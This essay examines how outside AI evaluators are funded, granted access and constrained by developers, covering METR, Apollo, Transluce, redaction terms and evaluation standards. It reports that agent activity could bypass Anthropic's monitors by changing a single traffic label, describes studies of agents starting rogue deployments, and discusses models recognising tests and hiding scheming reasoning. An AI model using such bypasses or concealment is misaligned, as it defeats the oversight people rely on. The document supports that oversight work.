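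In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, a result unfavorable to its client, OpenAI. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set.

The dispute shows that an evaluator's legal form can matter little. Epoch had no owners who would profit from the contract, yet it accepted a secrecy clause that kept its contributors from knowing about the funding. A rule against secret funding would have prevented most of the trouble, and a commercial evaluator could adopt one too. OpenAI's interest in FrontierMath also fits Hobbhahn's worry that developers pay more readily for tests of capability than for tests of safety.

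### The criticisms of METR

In his September proposal, Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared such evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak for that role.

SE Gyges says the main backers of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. SE Gyges suspects there was an unspoken understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits there is no proof.

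METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, though it ends with "many others". METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't mitigate. The policy would be more convincing if METR also published how much each large donor gives. Investors in Anthropic might want lenient reports, while donors who fund AI safety because they fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones, and nobody outside METR can judge which pressure is stronger without knowing the amounts.

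The personal ties are easier to document because METR has disclosed some of them. SE Gyges quotes its acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that some evaluators have been criticised for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. METR could recuse staff with close ties from particular projects, but the field is so small that it would struggle to avoid such ties altogether.

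METR's small size is a stronger concern. SE Gyges puts its staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. AI agents helped three people investigate a huge incident in six days, but the investigators had to trust agent work they couldn't fully check. METR could grow with more money, though it would have to compete with the salaries AI companies pay.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) suggests that small evaluators could get help if evaluators published as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and developers would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra acknowledges limits to this transparency. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code, and OpenAI's redactions kept some evidence private. Cotra worked on that investigation but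 was writing in a personal capacity.

METR also has no authority over developers. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas SE Gyges points out that Anthropic could remove METR. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI likewise told Curi that companies' voluntary reporting of incidents was good but relied on their goodwill. METR conceded much of this in 2024, when it said its early tests had not provided meaningful oversight.

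### Do evaluations help developers look safe?

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* goes further and argues that evaluations do harm. Its author advises ControlAI, a campaign group that the essay recommends to donors as an alternative to evaluators. The essay argues that developers should have to prove that their work won't cause human extinction, and that evaluators instead leave the public to prove that a particular model is dangerous. It also says that evaluators' silence about extinction reassures policymakers, and that evaluations achieve little unless laws require developers to act on the results. The author knows of no model that a company had to block, delay or restrict because of an outside evaluation.

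Commenters disagreed. One pointed out that the EU and several American states have passed AI laws, and said evaluators' work had often helped. Another argued that legislators can regulate more easily if competent evaluators already exist, because the law then only has to make their work compulsory. Cotra defends evaluators differently, arguing that developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders can be most useful by producing evidence that might eventually support proper standards.

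I find these replies persuasive against the proposal to stop evaluations, but they don't fully answer the charge about legitimacy. OpenAI can truthfully say that independent researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, even though they didn't examine its safeguards. METR stated this limit plainly, but many people will hear about the investigation without reading the report. We could expect a developer that wants credit for an outside investigation to mention what the investigation excluded.

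The essay also cites unnamed insiders who claim that evaluators can't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. METR's reviews of Anthropic contradict the strongest version of that claim. METR's admission about the Hugging Face report supports a milder version, that evaluators do criticise companies but word their criticism to protect future access.

Nonprofit status solves only some of these problems. It lets METR raise charitable money for research that nobody would buy. Epoch took OpenAI's money despite being a nonprofit, but METR can afford to refuse fees because donations would still pay its staff if a developer stopped cooperating. Donors could also pay for more researchers and computing power, but they can't make a developer give METR access.

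## Terms of access between developers and evaluators

A few laws now require outside audits, but an evaluator still gets access to an unreleased model mainly by signing a private contract with its developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees these contracts, although several evaluators described their terms in 2026. The terms determine which questions an evaluator can answer and how much of its findings it can publish.

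### Invitation and contract

The developer decides whether to invite an evaluator and what to let it examine. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects good results. Developers can also try to influence what all outside assessors test. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work.

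An evaluator can decline the invitation or propose a different scope. It probably has the most leverage before it signs, when the developer wants a credible outsider and the evaluator hasn't yet committed its staff. Charnock and colleagues would settle four matters at this stage:

- what the evaluator may see, and how it can request more
- how it must protect confidential information
- how it stays independent, which includes controlling the text of its report and refusing any payment that depends on the findings
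- what legal protection it has, such as a promise that the developer won't sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope

They want developers to grant relevant requests by default and to explain any refusal. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives the evaluator weaker terms, since Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks at the company but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. However, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A developer may refuse less often if it expects its refusals to be published.

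### Security and confidentiality

The developer sets most of the security rules. It can make evaluators use company laptops, log what they do, escort them around the building and forbid them to take copies away. Evaluators have good reason to accept these rules, because a developer can often show more to visitors in its own office than to remote testers, whose login details an attacker could steal. Remote testers also face stricter conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes security practices that the company has asked outside organisations to adopt if they test its pre-release models with weakened cyber safeguards. The request followed incidents in outside test environments.

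Some security rules can also weaken a review. If the developer controls the evaluator's notes, for example, it may learn of the evaluator's suspicions before the evaluator has checked them. Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are sensible, but a developer could stretch them to exclude a known critic. An evaluator could reasonably insist on written reasons for any rejection.

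Developers' lawyers worry about court-ordered disclosure as well as leaks. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could likewise become evidence against a developer. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer about a legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential. In return, the evaluator can insist that its staff keep their right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

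### How much access is enough

Evaluators need access to the model, information about it and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. At AL1, the evaluator sends prompts to the model, reads its answers and gets little information about it. This might be enough to evaluate a minor update. At AL2, the evaluator also gets substantial information about the model and partial access to its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, the evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further, and gets comprehensive information about the model. Further training can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

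The time evaluators get with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra days let evaluators repair a faulty test and run it again, which makes them less likely to exaggerate a danger or miss one.

Even with complete access to a model, an evaluator learns little about how the company uses it. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose therefore cover the whole company.

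| Level | What the auditor examines | How far the auditor must trust the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Heavily | The best current work reaches it |
| AAL-2 | The company's handling of risk as a whole, with more confidential information | Less heavily | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Little | Not yet feasible |
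| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | The auditor can rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

The evidence could include the model's internals, its training, governance records, staff interviews and the company's use of computing power, and the auditor needs more of it at each higher level. Records of computing use are particularly useful for detecting deception, since an auditor who can account for every chip can tell whether the company is training a model it hasn't mentioned.

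Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another option is to have an AI system summarise what the auditors can't read, though METR's analysis agents made errors with the Hugging Face transcripts, which is a reason for caution. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, a conclusion about a company's monitoring might expire when the company gives its agents new permissions.

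### Findings, redactions and publication

The evaluator normally reports to the developer first, which lets the developer correct mistakes and repair weaknesses before outsiders learn how to exploit them. OpenAI asks for time to do this in one of its seven principles. An evaluator can agree but insist on a deadline, because a developer could otherwise delay publication of an embarrassing finding by repairing the weakness slowly.

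After a review, the public may learn nothing, learn only that the review took place, or get a summary or a full report. Charnock and colleagues think that announcing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security, because readers may take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. They prefer detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would publish a reply that lists the recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and explains why it rejects the others.

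Redaction is harder to settle. Amodei has proposed that developers may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. These categories are broad, and the same finding can be both sensitive and unfavourable. If an evaluator discovered that a company's monitors miss half of its agents' activity, for example, that finding would be unfavourable, but it would also be sensitive on security and commercial grounds. The evaluator's best protection may be the right to state whether the redactions matter to its conclusions, so that readers at least know when something important is missing.

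Some contracts also have an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but the clause also means that readers mostly see the reviews that went well.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report as an experiment in terms

METR tried different terms in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined their internal AI agents as they stood between 16 February and 16 March to find out whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

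Each company received its private report first and approved which confidential facts about itself METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. The exercise seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since its scope was company-wide and it relied heavily on the companies' own answers.

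Each company could redact or anonymise its own confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each could also leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started the process and withdrew. Companies with the worst results had the most reason to leave, so this option could have made the industry look safer than it was.

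METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies affected its choices. They were one reason it offered the silent exit and objected to redactions only when the missing material seemed fairly important. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though most careful editors would cut such claims anyway. Its reluctance to challenge redactions is more worrying, because small omissions can together change a reader's impression even if no single one affects the conclusion.

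METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. That probably made it easier to recruit all four, but the pilot would have given little help to a customer or regulator who wanted to know which company managed its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Why Apollo wants evaluators inside earlier

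Until recently, most external evaluators tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training long before release.

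Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. In METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. Changing a single setting altered the label and let the agent's activity bypass the monitors entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider who tested the model alone could not have found it.

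Apollo Research also argued in May that evaluators need to examine models' internals, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. When Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. Asked whether it was being evaluated, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo became less confident that the low rate of misbehaviour meant much.

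Evaluators may learn more from earlier versions of a model than from the final one. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of samples that mentioned a possible test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Signs of scheming can also increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing out the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who sees only the final version may miss these signs. With access to several versions, the evaluator can look for when the behaviour changed and examine the training data from that period.

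Apollo would organise embedded evaluations around claims that an evaluator can confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its principles a minimal starting point, and warns that the evaluations may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors:

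1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer's monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

Basing an evaluation on a stated claim makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow test as broad reassurance. OpenAI also thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim a test was designed to examine. Apollo Research says this approach also lets an evaluator review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion about the claim. It says outsiders can build expertise on scheming by working with several developers, but only if such reviews become normal. Apollo sells evaluations of this kind, so it would gain if they became normal.

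The claim about internal use shows why breadth of access matters. Suppose one in 100,000 records of a model's work contains an attempt at subversion. An evaluator that reads 10,000 random records has about a 10% chance of seeing any, and would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Searching for suspicious records is more efficient, but it requires access to the search system and some confidence that the search works. If the developer chooses which records to hand over, the evaluator has to trust that choice.

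### The September pledges and the November pilots

In September, Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. A METR team has since started receiving this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outsiders access like an employee's, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

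OpenAI's pilots, announced in November, are much larger than the earlier visits. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's pilot at Anthropic. The six will examine Apollo's four claims in two stages. For the first stage, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz, they will get selected public and unreleased models, intermediate versions, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. They can also talk to OpenAI's researchers.

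An unusual condition bars Apollo from publishing information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from the spread of office gossip, but it also reduces one of the main benefits of working on site, which is that staff may mention problems nobody has written down. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

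METR's pilot covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model, training records and the output of OpenAI's monitors, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

Transluce is to have access to at least one internal-only model, the models' raw written reasoning, and many records from earlier training and tests. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the case for embedding evaluators depends largely on models that the public can't yet use. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

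Critics therefore think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the pilots far short of what he promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilots as credible work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Researchers from a group called Nightingale warned that the narrower pilot might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

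A pilot can be worthwhile without full access, because both sides have to arrange laptops and permissions and learn to settle disputes before attempting something bigger. But an inconclusive report from Apollo might mean that the evidence was mixed, or only that OpenAI didn't show Apollo enough of it.

### Objections to embedding

A developer can withdraw access it granted voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing this risk by fixing access rights in advance. A public announcement also helps, since people will ask questions if an evaluator leaves early. Neither measure protects an evaluator whose contract expires. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating the terms of that assessment while it writes its first report.

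Evaluators who work in an office with a developer's staff for months may adopt their assumptions. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company it has assessed, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation would be difficult for a group as small as METR, which would have to teach each newcomer how the developer's systems work. Review by colleagues elsewhere seems more practical, although they would need permission to see confidential evidence.

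Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a release. METR's Anthropic pilot apparently had no formal procedure for escalating concerns if Anthropic ignored them. Anthropic did fix one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, but a quick repair is far less disruptive than delaying a model. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. They concede that allowing evaluators to go to the government may deter developers from volunteering.

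Transluce's agreement lets it take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release over safety concerns, but the committee doesn't have to act on what Transluce reports. Transluce might also have to take a complaint about OpenAI to Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and co-founded Gray Swan, another testing organisation.

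Charnock and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of voluntary schemes. A developer that admits evaluators risks bad publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing access. The companies that least deserve criticism may therefore attract the most by embedding evaluators.

### Do paid and unpaid evaluators bargain differently?

Engagements so far offer little evidence that nonprofits which refuse fees demand better terms, even though they can walk away without losing income.

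| Engagement | Payment | Developer's power over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testing contracts, 2025 | OpenAI offers money or free use of models | Must approve publication in writing |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No fee | Could redact its own confidential facts or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | No fee, free computing | Could redact anything not already public, apart from an agreed account of the terms |
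| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | No fee | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | No fee, free computing | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo normally charges clients | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR refused payment for both projects but accepted very different terms. In May it won the right to publish an industry-wide report without the companies' approval, but in October it gave Anthropic a veto over a lighter review. The size and purpose of each project probably mattered more than payment. A report on four companies would have been very hard to write if any one of them could veto it, whereas a review of a single company's document depends entirely on that company.

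Apollo and Transluce reached similar terms with OpenAI in the same month, although one is a company and the other a nonprofit. The terms let both describe the limits on their work and explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI published common rules for its embedded assessments, so the terms may be similar because it offered everyone much the same contract. This comparison involves very few cases, and neither evaluator has published its full agreement.

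Payment could still influence what an evaluator does after signing, because a paid evaluator that disputes a redaction risks losing its next fee as well as its access.

Evaluators would probably gain more by bargaining together than by giving up fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that a developer can't shop around for a more accommodating auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused to work under an exit clause, a developer that wanted one would have few respected evaluators left to invite.

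## Sharing methods, staff and standards among evaluators

Evaluators need to know what the others are doing before they can bargain together, but they often don't know. They compete for staff and for access to the same few companies, and their contracts limit what they can tell each other. As a result, they sometimes repeat each other's work while nobody tests for other risks.

### Duplicated tests and neglected risks

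Many outside evaluators get a model only days before its release, so each picks tests it can finish in time, often without knowing what the others have picked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers largely decide what outsiders assess and who does it. Nobody outside the developer is responsible for checking that the tests cover all the important risks.

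INESIA, the French government's evaluation institute, recommends that evaluators with little time start with light tests and go deeper only if the results call for it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is good advice for one evaluator, but if five follow it separately, they may all run much the same light tests in the same week.

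Testing for the same flaw twice can be useful if the evaluators use different methods. Suppose a test has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous flaw. If a second evaluator uses an equally good method whose errors are unrelated to the first's, the chance that at least one of them catches the flaw is 84%. If the second evaluator runs the same benchmark with the same prompts, the chance stays close to 60%, and that evaluator might have done more good by testing for a risk that nobody else was examining.

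Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators neglect what happens when people use AI at work. The same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside evaluation. The company that screens applicants rarely has the developer's information, and the developer has little reason to pay for a study of someone else's hiring. The gap they describe is real, though several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would get more business if evaluators assessed these risks.

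Other tests are expensive, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These studies need many participants, so an evaluator can't start them three days before a release.

The usual remedy is to give each evaluator a different subject. Anthropic said in October that it was working with METR, Accenture (a consulting firm) and SecureBio (a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks), and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier developer to embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. But if the developer chooses the subjects, evaluators may still miss a risk that the developer would rather not examine. A public list of who is testing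 what, without results, would make these gaps easier to see and reveal few secrets.

### One test from research to routine use

Tests also pass from the people who design them to others who run them repeatedly. ProtocolQA shows how this can go wrong. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientists, published it in 2024 as part of LAB-Bench, a collection of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research. Each ProtocolQA question describes a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake, gives the disappointing result, and asks how to fix the procedure. FutureHouse wanted to know whether AI could help scientists, but the questions were also useful for safety testing because someone trying to make a biological weapon would need to fix failed experiments too.

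FutureHouse released most of LAB-Bench under an open licence and kept about a fifth of the questions private. Anyone, including a commercial evaluator that charges its clients, can run the public questions for free. This helped the test spread but brought FutureHouse no income for correcting or replacing questions.

OpenAI made ProtocolQA part of its routine testing. It took 108 questions, removed the answer options so models had to write their own, and paid for a new comparison with 19 experienced scientists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite this as an example of a developer altering a published test. They accept that such changes can improve a test but warn that outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. ProtocolQA now had two versions, and scores on one were a poor guide to scores on the other. Nobody was responsible for correcting both versions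 if a scientist found a wrong answer in the original.

A test like this loses value if models train on the published questions, which evaluators call contamination. The private questions help to detect it, because a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. The test also loses value once the best models all score near the top, because it is then "saturated" and can't show which is more capable. For safety purposes, a low score on an easy test is still reassuring, but a high score mostly means the developer needs a harder test.

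SecureBio tried to slow the spread of its Virology Capabilities Test questions into training data by sharing them only with selected developers and researchers. This gives SecureBio control over who uses the test, but models can still become too capable for the test to be useful.

Governments can also hand tests to firms. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chose the data company Scale AI as its first independent model evaluator. Scale argued that without outside firms, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and costly. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. This gave Meta's competitors a good reason not to let Scale test their unreleased models. A nonprofit or government that hands a test to a firm should keep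 the right to take it back if the firm's owners change.

### Standards for reusing and reporting tests

The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that outside evaluators designed their studies so differently that their results were hard to compare. Two documents are meant to make comparison easier. One standardises how developers report their tests, and the other gives evaluators advice on how to run them.

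McCaslin and colleagues wrote the reporting standard, STREAM. They include researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM is a checklist for the part of a model report that covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Among other things, the report should explain:

- which threat the test concerns, and what score would rule the danger in or out
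- how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers
- exactly which version of the model the developer tested, and which safeguards were on
- how human experts did on the same questions
- how long staff had to interpret the results before the release

If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body instead of the detail. STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could meet every requirement by thoroughly describing a bad test.

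It is hard to tell how widely developers have adopted STREAM, because it is voluntary and a company can follow parts of it without saying so. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three frontier model reports published before it. This gives a useful baseline but can't show whether STREAM changed anyone's behaviour.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals directly with the problem of handing over tests, because it advises outside evaluators on running automated tests that somebody else designed. The network consists of government institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They finished the document when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The US had hosted an earlier discussion in San Diego, according to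 NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI.

It advises evaluators to check whether a test is saturated, keep complete records, and compare their early results with published scores in case their copy of the model is faulty. It also advises them to split the questions, with a suggested starting point of 70–80% for finding the prompts and settings that bring out the model's abilities, and to report the score on the 20–30% they haven't used. Otherwise, they might keep adjusting the prompts until the score on the reported questions looks good.

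This is sound advice, but following it makes scores on a small test much less precise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by ISED's Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%. If an evaluator kept back a quarter of OpenAI's 108 ProtocolQA questions and reported the score on those 27, a score of 83% would be consistent with a true rate from about 65% to 93%, which is too wide a range to tell most competing models apart. A shared test therefore needs many more questions than one team would write for its own use.

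*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives evaluators there guidance that they are not obliged to follow. It leaves out AI agents, attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of METR's and Apollo's work. Cheap automated tests are the easiest to standardise, so the guidance could encourage more of the tests that evaluators already duplicate. The network plans to focus on agents next.

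### Staff who move

Most nonprofits can't match a frontier developer's pay, but they can still recruit good people. Transluce said in a fundraising appeal that it regularly competes with top AI labs for staff and wins. It had an incentive to say this to donors, but it has hired researchers from Google DeepMind, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, used to be acting director of CAISI. People also leave nonprofits for companies. Rajiv Dattani, for example, was METR's chief operating officer before he co-founded AIUC, the company that insures and certifies AI agents.

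Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left the nonprofit Epoch AI and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, in April 2025. Besiroglu had earlier apologised for Epoch AI's secrecy over FrontierMath. Mechanize builds simulated tasks on which developers train their models. Critics complained that Epoch AI's donors had paid to develop skills that would now speed up AI.

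People who build tests for AI agents can easily switch to building training environments. An evaluator has to invent a realistic task, build a computer environment where the agent can attempt it, and write software to score the result. A training environment needs the same parts, but the developer uses the score to reward the model. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Mechanize, which builds training environments, was offering engineers $500,000 a year and had worked with Anthropic. Hobbhahn's worry that commercial evaluators will drift towards selling training environments also applies to nonprofits, because their staff can leave to do it.

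When experienced staff leave an evaluator, they take knowledge that isn't in the records, such as why they dropped a question or which results they distrusted. They may also know where a test is weak. But someone who has worked at a developer can tell a nonprofit where to look for problems.

Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder. Researchers who accept lower pay at a nonprofit would also lose the option of moving directly to a well-paid job at one of those companies. The nonprofit could pay people while they wait. Paying five people $250,000 each for a one-year wait would cost $1.25 million, a lot for a small organisation but not for a large foundation.

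### Findings that evaluators can't share

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement that stops an evaluator from publishing a finding will usually also stop it from sharing it with other evaluators.

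When METR worked on Anthropic's monitoring, it was able to publish how an agent's activity could bypass the monitors, so evaluators at other companies can now look for the same weakness. If Anthropic had insisted on secrecy, each evaluator would have had to find it on its own.

The break-ins that began in Irregular's test environment are a less certain example, because there is no public evidence that confidentiality delayed their discovery. An early warning to everyone who used the environment would still have been valuable.

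In 2025, the developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other, but outside evaluators aren't part of that agreement. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel and co-authors, 2025) proposes a similar system for independent researchers. It would include a common form for reporting flaws, protection for the people who report them, and a way of coordinating reports so that they reach every affected developer. NIST runs an AI consortium that aims to create a shared space for knowledge and data.

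Flaw reports work best for problems in models that anyone can study, and less well for what an evaluator learns inside a company. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer. Evaluators could also share the general lesson without identifying the company. For example, they could warn others to check whether agents can change the label that monitors rely on, which would reveal very little about Anthropic's software. Contracts could automatically allow evaluators to share such lessons once the developer has fixed the flaw.

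### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, its standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, at a launch in San Diego in December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at the launch from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND, among others. Stosz is the standard's lead author, and his co-authors include staff of METR and SecureBio.

The AEF-1 standard applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally can examine its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which might not have been enough. AEF-1 makes poor access easier to notice, though it can't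 give an evaluator better access.

The Forum's letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Staff from all three helped write the standard, so their support was predictable. A commitment from a developer would mean more, because developers decide how much access and time evaluators get.

The letter also sets standards that many current arrangements do not meet. One is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. On the day the Forum published the letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide embedded evaluation. The two companies had formed a joint business group the previous December to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so Accenture does not seem to meet this standard.

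Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. He imagines an evaluator assessing an AI company run by his sister, who offers him a job at four times his salary during the assessment. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover pending job offers, recent jobs or past consulting. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, which matters for a firm like Scale. It also allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

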